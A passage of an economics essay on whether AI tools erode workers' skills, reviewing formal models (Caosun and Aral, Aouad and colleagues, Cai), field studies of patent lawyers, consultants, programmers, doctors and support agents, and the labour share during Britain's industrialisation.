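| III | Total | Lower | Customer service scripts | does not occur | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| IV | Partial | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | 1.25 to 2.75 | does not occur |
| V | Total | Higher | Data entry, standard letters | above 2.75 | above 1.15 |

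In Region III the firm gives the whole job to the tool and the worker's skill falls to zero, yet the tool alone produces less than she used to. This can happen only if using the tool remains nearly as valuable as its use spreads to harder tasks, which in this case means a γ below 0.25. A higher β makes Region IV more likely, because output then still depends on the worker's judgement even when she uses the tool heavily.

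With γ = 1, long-run output differs from 1 by (α − 0.75) × (α − 1.25) / 4. The patient worker's long-run loss in Region II is therefore largest in the worked example, where α = 1 and long-run output is about 1.6% lower. With γ = 0.15, long-run output at the same α is about 10% lower. Across Region II, the long-run loss first grows as the tool improves and then shrinks.

Output jumps at adoption in both Region II and Region IV, so a firm cannot tell from early productivity figures which of the two it is in. The examples in the table are also based on judgement rather than measurement. Caosun and Aral checked whether the split between α and β fits real experiments, using the O\*NET database's ratings of how much judgement an occupation needs as a stand-in for β. Among seven experiments, these ratings separated the three in which weaker workers gained most from the two in which stronger workers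 did. But Caosun and Aral had no stand-in for α, and they acknowledge that firms have no practical way yet to tell whether a particular use of a tool has crossed the line.

### When novices and experts separate for good

If β is above 1, the process corrects itself, because a skilled worker uses the tool more, loses some skill, and then uses it less. If β is below 1, the tool partly replaces skill, so novices gain more from it and use it more. They then lose skill or fail to build it, which makes the tool even more attractive to them. If this feedback is strong enough, people who start below some level of skill end up with none, while those who start above it reach their full potential.

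Caosun and Aral illustrate this with full skill of 5, β = 0.3, α = 2.5, γ = 1 and κ = 0.1, a rate at which expertise takes about a decade to build. They put the dividing line at a skill of 1.67 and the discount rate at 0.10, but 1.67 is the line for someone who ignores the future completely. At a discount rate of 0.10, the cost of lost practice is 0.1 × 5/0.2 = 2.5, which equals α, so the best choice at any skill level is not to use the tool.

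An impatient manager does produce the split. For simplicity, suppose he must give the tool either all of a person's work or none of it. With the tool, a person of skill S at first produces 1.5 + 0.3 × S. The table compares a novice with skill 0.5 to a colleague with skill 1.

| | Novice, tool | Novice, no tool | Colleague, tool | Colleague, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 1.65 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
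| Output in the long run | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Value at the manager's rate (0.33) | 4.89 | 4.69 | 5.24 | 5.85 |
| Value at the worker's rate (0.10) | 15.75 | 27.50 | 16.50 | 30.00 |

The manager gives the tool to workers with skill below about 0.63, so the novice gets it and her colleague works without it. The novice's output more than triples at once, but within three years she would have produced more without the tool. In the long run her colleague produces over three times as much as she does. The tool keeps this gap open, although it would seem to close it. Both workers would have preferred to go without it.

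A firm could therefore wait until workers are above the line before giving them the tool. Caosun and Aral warn that a firm that doesn't wait may have nobody to promote into its middle ranks.

### Two other models of the loss

A short-sighted manager is only one possible cause of the loss of skill. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model a worker who chooses her own effort without considering how it will affect her skill. In the model, output rises with the sum of her skill, her effort and the tool's help, but more slowly as the sum grows. When the tool helps more, she puts in less effort, and because workers learn through effort, fewer of them become highly skilled.

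Suppose output is twice the square root of the sum, and each unit of effort costs the worker 1. A novice has a skill of 0 and an expert has a skill of 2. Novices become experts at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and experts become novices again at a rate of 0.5.

| Help from the tool | Novice's effort | Share of experts | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 69% | 2.57 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 60% | 2.64 |
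| 1 | 0 | 17% | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 17% | 3.02 |

A weak tool raises output slightly and a strong one raises it a lot, but the tool in between leaves output 13% lower than having no tool. A better tool never lowers the output of workers at a given skill level, so the average falls only because there are fewer experts. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with two skill levels, output falls in the middle range only if skill decays fast enough and learning responds strongly enough to effort, relative to how output responds to the tool. If workers forget very little, nearly all of them eventually become experts and better tools always raise output.

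They also show that an unreliable tool can lower output without eroding any skill. Suppose a task is worth 1, and the worker counts the effort of doing it as a loss of 0.5. If a tool does the task correctly 40% of the time, she does it herself and output stays at 1. If the tool succeeds 60% of the time, she relies on it and output falls to 0.6. She is better off, because she gets 0.6 with no effort instead of 0.5 after subtracting her effort, but her employer gets less.

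The problem disappears if she can check the result before deciding how hard to work, and skilled people are better at checking. With the 60% tool, a worker who recognises good and bad results at least 60% of the time will redo work that looks wrong, and a less accurate worker won't. The more skilled worker therefore puts in more effort and keeps learning. The workforce can split into groups in this way even though the tool adds the same amount to everyone's work, whereas in Caosun and Aral's model the split depends on a tool that adds less to the work of skilled people.

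Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, finds a loss even when workers choose for themselves and look ahead. In the model, workers try to predict changing conditions, such as the best strategy in a market, and skill is the precision of their predictions. The AI learns from a record of what all workers have done. A worker who doesn't use the AI adds new information to that record, but one who delegates mostly repeats what it already contains. Each worker's effect on the record is tiny, so they all ignore it, and the tool gets worse for everyone.

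Cai chose the model's parameters to fit how American wages grow with experience, and assumed that people who delegate everything learn a quarter as fast as people who work unaided. In the next table, all new workers start at the lowest skill level. The last column is for a hypothetical planner who decides how much each worker uses AI and takes the shared record into account.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a planner |
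|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to AI | 0% | 88% | 39% |
| Average skill | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Quality of the shared record | 34.5 | 18.1 | 27.4 |

Most workers settle at a skill of about 16, and a smaller group reaches almost 30. The average worker's current payoff is 1.1% higher than before AI, but the expected lifetime payoff, averaged over the workforce, is 12.9% lower. New entrants still expect to do 13.8% better than entrants did before AI, because the tool helps beginners so much right away. A planner would raise the current payoff by a further 12.3% in the long run, but the gain shrinks to about 0.3% after counting the years it takes to rebuild skill. The planner also leaves some workers dependent on AI, because they could not recover enough skill within a career to make the effort worthwhile.

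| | Who chooses | What they ignore | Why output is lower than it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caosun and Aral | A manager or the firm | Years beyond their own horizon | Workers lose practice |
| Aouad and colleagues | The worker | Her own future skill, and which results are bad | Workers put in less effort |
| Cai | The worker | Other people's need for good data | Workers learn less and the tool gets worse |

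Lengthening managers' horizons would therefore help with only one of these problems. A worker who is happy to let the tool do her work needs a reason to make an effort, and Cai's workers would need a reward for the information they produce.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Caosun and Aral measure the trap against a worker who is already at full skill when the tool arrives. With β = 1, a worker's starting skill doesn't affect what she gains or loses, because using the tool lowers her later skill by the same amount wherever she starts. But a lower starting skill can hide the loss. In the worked example, the output of a worker who starts with a skill of 0.5 climbs steadily from 0.61 to 0.98. Her employer would see only improvement, even though an identical colleague without the tool would overtake her after seven years.

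The forgetting rate κ is a bigger uncertainty, since 0.3 is only an illustrative value. Cai cites a study of endoscopists whose detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after three months in which they used AI for about half of their examinations. If that rate is a fair measure of skill, κ would have to be about 2.2 to produce such a fast fall. A patient worker with α = 1 would then give the tool only 2% of her work, and the long-run loss would be negligible.

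This reassuring result depends on people relearning as fast as they forget. Suppose instead that they forget at a rate of 2.2 and learn at a rate of 0.3. Giving the tool 12.5% of the work would then halve long-run skill and reduce output to 0.60. A firm that knew this would use the tool less, but one that wrongly believed both rates were 0.3 would lose 40% of its output. Caosun and Aral say that their conclusions hold when the two rates differ. The direction of the effect does stay the same, but its size changes a great deal.

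*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) proposes a way to estimate such numbers. It relates the forgetting rate to the half-life of an unpractised skill, and suggests testing the prediction by measuring people's AI use and unaided skill on a common scale. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stops using the tool recovers the lost skill, but in the coevolution model lost skill makes AI more attractive, so widespread use can persist even after the conditions that caused it have changed. However, AI-assisted work also becomes less distinctive when everyone produces it, which makes working without AI pay better. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) examines the same kind of lock-in with simulations of 5,000 people, in which the chance that everyone ends up using AI varies with the skill of those who work without it.

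Caosun and Aral also assume that any use of the tool reduces practice. A tool that explained its reasoning might teach its users, and a programmer who delegates routine code might become better at designing systems. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that such gains could leave workers better off even in Region II. Singh and colleagues assume that workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill whatever they delegate. Cai allowed moderate use to speed up learning and still found a trap, as long as full delegation slowed learning. This trap requires only that heavy use be harmful, a weaker assumption than Caosun and Aral's.

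Caosun and Aral's model holds the technology fixed, although real tools improve. A rise in α from 1 to 1.25 would remove the patient worker's long-run loss. But the manager who discounts at 0.33 would respond by using the tool even more, and long-run output under his choice would stay below 1 until α reached about 1.52. Habit may also offset some of the improvement. They cite research in which people checked a new system's results carefully at first and later accepted them passively, which lowers β in the model. A use of AI that starts in Region IV could therefore move into Region II with no change in the software.

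### If the tool alone beats the worker

Better tools also raise a more basic objection, that losing a skill seems harmless if a tool does the whole job better than a person can. Few people regret that clerks can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads. In the model, this objection holds for output. In Region V the tool alone produces more than the worker did at her best, so output is higher even when her skill is zero. Steady-state loss is possible only while some of her skill is still useful.

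Rare tasks are one reason to keep a skill that the tool usually makes unnecessary. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, point out that Caosun and Aral's model has no randomness, and build one in which tasks arrive at random. Some tasks build skill, some are routine, and a few are so new that only a highly skilled person can do them. On a task that builds skill, a low-skilled worker earns 15 by delegating it to the AI and 10 by doing it herself, but doing it herself gives her a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. A novel task earns 100 if a highly skilled worker does it and 1 if the AI does.

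With Yang and colleagues' numbers, and the remaining tasks split evenly between instructive and routine ones, practice is worthwhile once about one task in forty is novel. The worker should then do the instructive tasks herself and delegate the routine ones. That threshold is low, but the reward of 100 was chosen as an illustration, and the argument weakens as tools become able to do work that used to count as novel.

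Skill also helps people judge whether the tool is right. Brookings describes an experiment in which consultants were given a problem the AI could not solve and followed its confident answers because they lacked the expertise to see the mistakes. This is a good reply where tools still fail in ways an expert would notice. It is weaker if the tool fails less often than the expert who checks it, since her corrections might then do more harm than good.

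Cai replies that the AI's quality depends on what skilled people do, so his argument does not require failures. Better processing cannot extract information that nobody produced. In his model, making the AI twenty times better at processing data raises the share of work that people give it from 88% to 99%, and raises the planner's gain from 12.3% to 36.6%. Cai accepts that AI can improve without human data where a computer can check the result, as in games, formal mathematics and predicting protein structures. His argument applies best to work such as legal analysis, where the quality of a decision becomes clear only later, and it would weaken if AI learned to gather evidence of that quality for itself.

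Even where the objection is right about output, it fails for the worker. Once the tool alone does better than she can, anyone with access to it can produce what she produces, and her next employer has no reason to pay her extra for a skill she has lost. Caosun and Aral's calculation leaves this out by counting all that she and the tool produce as her payoff. If she were paid only for her unaided skill, her lifetime value in the worked example would be 8.04 under the manager's choice and 9.06 under the usage that maximises output at her own rate, both below the 10 she would have had without the tool.

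## What output figures miss, and what tests without the tool show

### Skill as an asset that no account records

A haulage firm that stops servicing its lorries saves money for a year or two. Its accounts still include depreciation, an estimate of the value the lorries lose each year, so part of the wear counts against the saving. A firm whose staff stop practising a skill can make a similar saving, but its accounts include no charge for the lost skill.

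Accounting rules generally keep employees' skill off the balance sheet because the firm doesn't control it, since people can leave and take it with them. Firms record a training course as a cost in the year they pay for it, and nobody records what people learn by doing the work. Similarly, national statisticians count software and research as investment, which adds to gross domestic product, but they don't count a trainee's growing ability.

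An hour of work often produces something for a customer and some practice for the person doing it, and only the customer's part counts as output. As Brookings points out, a junior analyst who writes a memo with a lot of help from AI and one who writes it alone hand in memos that look the same. The analyst with AI seems more productive to any manager who counts memos. If the tool has taken away the practice, the firm has more memos and a smaller stock of skill. A complete account would subtract the loss:

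output after wear = measured output − (skill lost × value of a unit of skill)

In the worked example of the augmentation trap, a unit of skill is worth 2.5 at the worker's own discount rate.

| At the start | No tool | Worker's choice | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to the tool | 0% | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Measured output | 1 | 1.109 | 1.193 |
| Skill lost per year | 0 | 0.038 | 0.079 |
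| Value of the skill lost | 0 | 0.094 | 0.196 |
| Output after wear | 1 | 1.016 | 0.997 |

Under the manager's choice, measured output rises by 19%, but after subtracting the charge for wear, it is slightly lower than without the tool. The corrected figures are in the same proportion as her lifetime totals of 10, 10.16 and 9.97, because the charge counts losses early that ordinary figures show only years later.

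Few firms could fill in such a table, since they would need to know how fast their people forget and what the lost skill is worth. They also have less reason to try when the skill is general, because much of the loss then falls on the worker. Because firms' accounts leave out workers' skills, they can also miss the gains from a tool that teaches people.

### Writing code and releasing software

Output figures can mislead even apart from the question of skill, because the size of the gain depends on which stage of the work is counted. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages for more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Programmers save their changes in bundles called commits, then send a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes before they are added to the project. When a version is ready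 for users, they publish a release.

Demirer and colleagues combined these public records with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active programmer from the same calendar week a year earlier, before that programmer's colleagues and rivals were likely to be using the same tools. The table gives the effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work unattended.

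| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted commits would report a gain of 180%, and one who counted releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people still have to review, combine and launch what the AI writes, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. If code and human work had equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the sums simple), the formula would be

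output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 17 raises output by 26%, and adding more code would not raise output further.

The number of new applications also rose in three of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in the first three months after release did not rise in any store. Many of the additional applications may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and it is unclear from the data which explanation is right. The data also exclude software that companies write for internal use. The comparison was not randomised, although programmers who adopted AI had followed similar trends to the others beforehand.

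If releases depend on people who can read code and spot problems in it, a firm that lets this skill decline worsens its own bottleneck. Counts of code don't measure the skill, and release counts show its decline only after it has slowed releases, so detecting it earlier requires testing workers without the tool.

### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues tested American patent lawyers with and without AI assistance. The most important part of a patent is its claims, the sentences that define what it protects. Lawyers usually need years of supervised practice to write claims that will hold up in court.

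Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the trial, reports that the researchers invited 24 law firms that regularly draft patents for Google, and 11 agreed to take part. The firms nominated 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the introduction. Of these, 90 chosen at random received InFlow, an AI writing tool that could rewrite passages, suggest text, comment on drafts and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 worked with their usual legal software.

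After about ten days and again after about ninety, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from an imaginary inventor's notes and drawings. Only the InFlow group could use AI. At the end, everybody also worked without AI to correct a draft full of mistakes. Some of the mistakes were words such as "must" or "essential", which can narrow a patent unnecessarily. Lawyers from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

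With AI, the drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better after ten days and 0.38 better after ninety. The earlier gain would move a lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of a hundred. Juniors, who had less than seven years' experience, gained more than seniors. In the test without AI, however, seniors gained more. Those who had used InFlow scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't, while juniors showed no average gain. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, the juniors' scores split, with more strong results and more weak ones. In an interview with Fortune, Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*).

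This is mostly evidence against skill erosion, at least over three months. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that lawyers who had used AI scored on average 0.32 standard deviations higher in the unaided test than lawyers who had not. Juniors didn't get worse on average, but they learned nothing extra from using AI, and a law firm that judged them by their drafts would think they had learned a lot.

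Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and only seven of them were in the comparison group. With groups that small, a simple comparison of averages has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors could have gained or lost a good deal of skill. The same rough calculation for the 67 seniors gives a margin of about 0.5, so their gain is also less certain than it looks, though a more careful analysis could narrow the margin.

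About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the last test, in almost equal proportions from both groups. That is reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each group. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lists up to 350 participants and correction tasks in both rounds. The reported results include only one such task, at the end, so nobody can compare a lawyer's unaided score with her own earlier one. The graders also often disagreed, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.47 to 0.59.

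Google ran and funded the trial and employed six of the seven authors, and the law firms depend on Google for work. The registration lists Google's "product user acquisition goals" as one reason for making the AI group twice as large. But a company that wanted to sell the tool to law firms would have been unlikely to want the juniors' result.

### Consultants and programmers learning something new

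The patent lawyers were practising a skill they already had, but Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, studied people working outside their own field. They gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had never written code, tasks the firm would normally give to a data scientist. Some of the consultants had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and twenty minutes of training in using it. The others had the same amount of training in using websites that programmers consult. Each consultant did two ninety-minute tasks.

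The researchers scored the work against work by the firm's own data scientists, who did the same tasks without AI. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than consultants without it in coding, 20 higher in statistics and 17 higher in prediction. ChatGPT users who already knew a little coding matched the data scientists in coding and statistics. Afterwards everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than those who hadn't.

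This is unusually clear evidence of job deskilling, since a tool let people do tasks that had needed a specialist, but it is weak evidence of skill erosion. Three hours is too short to become a data scientist by any method, and the consultants with ordinary websites did not outscore the ChatGPT users on the final questions either. But using ChatGPT did make people more likely to overrate it and worse at guessing which problems it could solve, which is a useful skill for anyone who has to check its work. Many participants also dropped out. The researchers count 986 consultants as involved in the trial and 573 in its main sample, and 487 submitted work.

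Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that AI hindered learning. They asked 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python to write two features using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, and the others had the web and Trio's instructions. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

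Programmers with the assistant took a median of about 19.5 minutes, against 23 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had used it scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, or about 0.74 standard deviations, according to Engineer's Codex, a blog about software engineering. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults). Even measured output hardly rose, so an employer would have gained little to offset the lost learning.

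The result is about failing to gain a skill. Participants took the quiz right after the task, so their scores don't show whether the gap would last. A programmer who works with Trio every day for a year may catch up. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the finding goes against their employer's commercial interest.

### Doctors who had the skill already

The best-known case of experts losing ability, which Cai cites, comes from a 2025 study of endoscopists in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations they did without AI, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

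Unlike a quiz, this study measured real work with a result that matters to patients. But it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software, so other changes between the two periods, such as different patients or busier doctors, could explain part of the fall.

The speed of the fall is also puzzling, because experienced doctors seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the software looking too. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill, and they might recover quickly once they knew that the software was off for good. A missed adenoma could harm the patient in either case.

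*AI's Skill Atrophy Trap* (2026), an article about workplace technology, groups this study with a trial in which 758 consultants worked with AI. They finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, but were 19% less likely to solve a problem that lay beyond the AI's ability. These errors are not a sign that the consultants' skill had declined, although the article treats them as one. The consultants had the AI when they made the errors, and people can follow bad advice without having lost any skill. The trial did not test what the consultants could do without the AI.

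### Customer-support agents who kept some of their gains

The largest study of the subject found that workers learned from the tool. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents who answered questions in online chats. The agents' firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting. The assistant read the conversation and suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore.

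Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the least skilled, who also did better work. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

Technical faults sometimes shut the assistant down. Agents could not choose when this happened and still had customers to help, so the outages served as an accidental test of how they worked without it. Agents who had used the assistant handled chats faster during outages than they had before they received it. If they had only been copying its replies, their speed should have fallen back to its earlier level. The improvement was larger among agents who had used the assistant longer, as one would expect if they were learning.

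The evidence is strong because the test took place at work, over many months, with thousands of people. But the outages mostly show how quickly agents could close a chat. The Slow Panic's *The apprenticeship cliff* objects that the firm's own measures defined the job, so the study could not record everything agents used to learn in the four months of experience that the assistant let them skip. That is a fair point about what the study can prove, but the essay has no evidence that agents learned anything important in those months. Agents may also have memorised a few good replies, which is a real skill in that job but might not help them in another.

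The assistant could suggest good replies because the firm had good agents. Its developer trained the model on the firm's past conversations and used top performers' records to identify which replies succeeded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to others, and new agents began to write more like experienced ones.

The best agents therefore supplied the most valuable part of the tool and got the least from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no payment to them for this, and raise the question of whether and how firms should pay people for such data. If an agent's bonus depends on how she ranks among her colleagues, helping to train the assistant could even lower her pay. Besides gaining speed, the firm now had part of the agents' know-how in software that stays when they leave. Previously that know-how was in their heads and did not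 appear on any balance sheet.

A randomised trial on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found a similar split between weak and strong agents. Customers' ratings rose most for agents in the lowest fifth before the trial. Ratings fell for agents in the top fifth, and their customers were more likely to come back with the same problem. The best agents may have accepted suggestions worse than their own answers. The trial did not test anybody without the assistant, and the paper leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

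There is also contrary evidence from legal training. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses an experiment in which law students who used AI early in their work did better later without it. He also argues that using AI well takes the habits lawyers learn for court, such as asking for the other side's arguments. This would explain why experienced patent lawyers got more out of InFlow than juniors did, but it doesn't easily explain the gains among the students, who had even less experience than the juniors.

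### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Time with the tool | Result with the tool | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | 133 patent lawyers, of whom 91 finished | 3 months | Drafts 0.38 standard deviations better | Seniors 0.45 better, juniors no average gain |
| Wiles and colleagues | 573 consultants | 3 hours | 17 to 49 points higher | No gain |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | One session | No clear saving in time | 0.74 standard deviations lower on a quiz |
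| Colonoscopy study | Experienced doctors | About 3 months | Not part of this comparison | Adenomas found in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | Several months | 15% more problems solved per hour | Part of the gain remained during outages |

The entries in the last column are not directly comparable. A quiz minutes after a task measures something different from a doctor's success rate over three months. The programmers were also compared with people who had learned without AI, while the doctors were compared with themselves. Even so, tools that raised output left people better, worse or about the same at working without them, so output figures alone can't be used to predict changes in skill.

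Some of the differences could come from how much thinking the tool leaves to the person. A patent lawyer who uses InFlow has to decide whether a suggested claim is good. A senior lawyer can do that, but a junior may simply accept the suggestion. Screening software does the looking that a doctor needs to practise. The support agents saw examples of better replies many times a day, and good replies in their job are easy to recognise and imitate. This explanation fits the five cases, but others might too, and no experiment has tried the same tool in two jobs that differ only in how much judgement they leave to people.

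### Tools and habits that preserved learning

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used the same assistant in different ways, and those who left all the coding to it learned least. According to Anthropic, those who understood Trio better had asked the assistant to explain its code, asked it follow-up questions, or written the code themselves and asked only about concepts. Employers might not get the same result by telling people to ask for explanations, because the programmers chose their own approach, and the curious ones might have learned more with any tool.

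Experiments with tools designed to teach are a stronger test, because the researcher decides who gets which version. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a learning system that places people in realistic situations, such as a legal case in a study based on the bar examination. Its users improved by 0.56 standard deviations more than people who used an ordinary chat assistant, with a likely range from 0.10 to 1.05. Compared with an assistant instructed to act as a teacher, the advantage was 0.34 and could have been zero. Telling an ordinary model to teach may therefore achieve part of the benefit at much lower cost. The researchers measured learning immediately, so nobody knows how much of it lasted.

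*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a five-month trial in Taipei that offers a model for testing one feature at a time. High-school students learning Python all had the same lessons and chatbot, and only the order of the practice problems differed between the two groups. They took the final exam in person without digital devices, so the chatbot could not help them answer the questions.

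A student uses a learning tool in order to learn, but an employee has a deadline, and an assistant that answers her question with another question will seem slow. The support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues are the best sign that a tool for ordinary work can teach without slowing anyone down. InFlow also gave feedback and left the lawyers in charge of the text, but juniors showed no average gain.

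### What the experiments leave open about firms

The tools in these studies were already old by the end of 2026. The support agents' assistant was based on GPT-3, the consultants used GPT-4, the programmers used GPT-4o, and InFlow switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro during the trial. Newer models do more of a task on their own. That probably gives users less practice, but it also makes some of the lost skill less useful. The old experiments cannot show which effect matters more. None of the studies lasted long enough to show what happens to a junior over the years it takes to become a senior. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, makes the same point about the patent trial.

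A firm could run its own test more cheaply than a university could. Singh and colleagues suggest periodically having workers do some tasks without the AI. If their unaided results decline after months of heavy AI use, the firm can use the decline to estimate how fast skill erodes. It would lose a little output on those tasks but learn whether its productivity figures leave out a loss of skill that it will have to pay for later.

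None of these experiments tests why firms adopt such tools. In the trials with lawyers, consultants and programmers, researchers decided who got the AI so they could measure its effects. The support firm chose its own assistant, but the study contains no evidence that it wanted less skilled agents, and the agents became more capable. Evidence about motive would have to come from firms' own choices, such as which of two tools they buy when one teaches better and the other is faster. If a firm measured its workers' unaided skill, saw it fall and kept the faster tool, that would show it was willing to accept the loss. Showing that it wanted the loss would require evidence that it paid more for the tool that taught less.

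## Who received the gains

The final step in the argument is that the gain from automation goes mainly to the firm. Even a firm with many applicants to choose from may lose that gain if competitors undercut its prices, or have to share it with workers who can demand higher pay or a shorter working day.

Suppose ten people in a workshop each work eight hours a day and together make 80 chairs a day. Each chair sells for $50 and uses $20 worth of wood, leaving $30 for pay and profit. Pay is $21 an hour. Somebody then finds a better way to hold the wood in place, which costs nothing and raises output per hour by a quarter. The table shows four ways to use the gain, assuming the workshop can sell every chair.

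| | Before | Higher pay | Higher profit | Lower price | Shorter day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs a day | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Hours worked a day | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Price of a chair | $50 | $50 | $50 | $44 | $50 |
| Pay per hour | $21.00 | $28.50 | $21.00 | $21.00 | $26.25 |
| Profit a day | $720 | $720 | $1,320 | $720 | $720 |
| Labour share | 70% | 76% | 56% | 70% | 70% |

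Output per hour is 25% higher in each of the last four columns, but the owner gains in only one of them.

### Pay, output and the labour share

The labour share is the part of income that firms pay to workers. Dividing pay by income links it to productivity:

labour share = (pay per hour / price of output) / output per hour

The price of output here leaves out materials, so it is $30 for a chair at first. To find out what workers can buy with their pay, one also has to allow for the prices of the things they buy:

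growth in what an hour's pay buys = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour share + growth in the price of output − growth in the prices workers pay

Small percentage changes can be added, but large ones have to be multiplied as ratios. If the owner takes the gain, output per hour is 1.25 times as high and the labour share is 0.8 times as high. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, pay buys what it did before. If customers take the gain, the labour share stays at 70%, but the price of a chair, excluding the wood, falls from $30 to $24, which is 0.8 times as high. The product is again 1, so workers who don't buy chairs are no better off in either case.

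The formula holds by definition, so it cannot explain why a labour share changed. It also combines all workers' pay, so a firm that pays its machine operators less and its engineers more can keep the same labour share.

### Britain between 1780 and 1840

The best-known case of output growing faster than pay is Britain in the early nineteenth century. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor, and Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that he was largely right. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while average pay, adjusted for the prices workers faced, rose by 12%. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 55% to 49%, a smaller fall than the drop of nearly a quarter that these figures would imply if all prices had moved together. Over the same period, the yearly return on capital roughly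 doubled.

The pattern reversed between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%, and workers recovered the share they had lost.

Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital, and his explanation does not depend on jobs needing less skill. New inventions raised the demand for machinery, buildings and towns, and since labour was a poor substitute for these, their owners took a larger share of income. They saved part of it, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to grow with output. When Allen simulated the same inventions without population growth, the pause in wages disappeared because the country had fewer additional workers to equip.

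Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the figures.

| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | What workers' earnings could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Allen's headline figures | 46% | 12% |
| Allen's method and price index, as Crafts recalculated them | 39% | 18% |
| Crafts, with newer data on output | 38% | 21% |
| Clark's wage series | – | 47% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf's wage series | – | 35% |

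Clark, who also studied factory discipline, concluded that workers gained more than anybody else. Allen replied that Clark's price index improved some parts of the older one and worsened others, and that a pause in wages appears even in Clark's index. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage series either. His main objection to Allen concerns prices. Allen calculated the labour share from what wages could buy, but the share depends on wages relative to the price of what the country produced. Much of that was cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper fast, while workers spent most of their money on food. With Crafts's figures, the formula for pay becomes:

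| 1780 to 1840 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1.38 |
| Labour share | 1.04 |
| Price of British output relative to workers' cost of living | 0.84 |
| What a worker's earnings could buy | 1.21 |

The labour share rose slightly, but workers' living standards lagged behind output because the goods they made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Cotton made up 42% of British exports by 1816, so a good part of the gain went to customers abroad.

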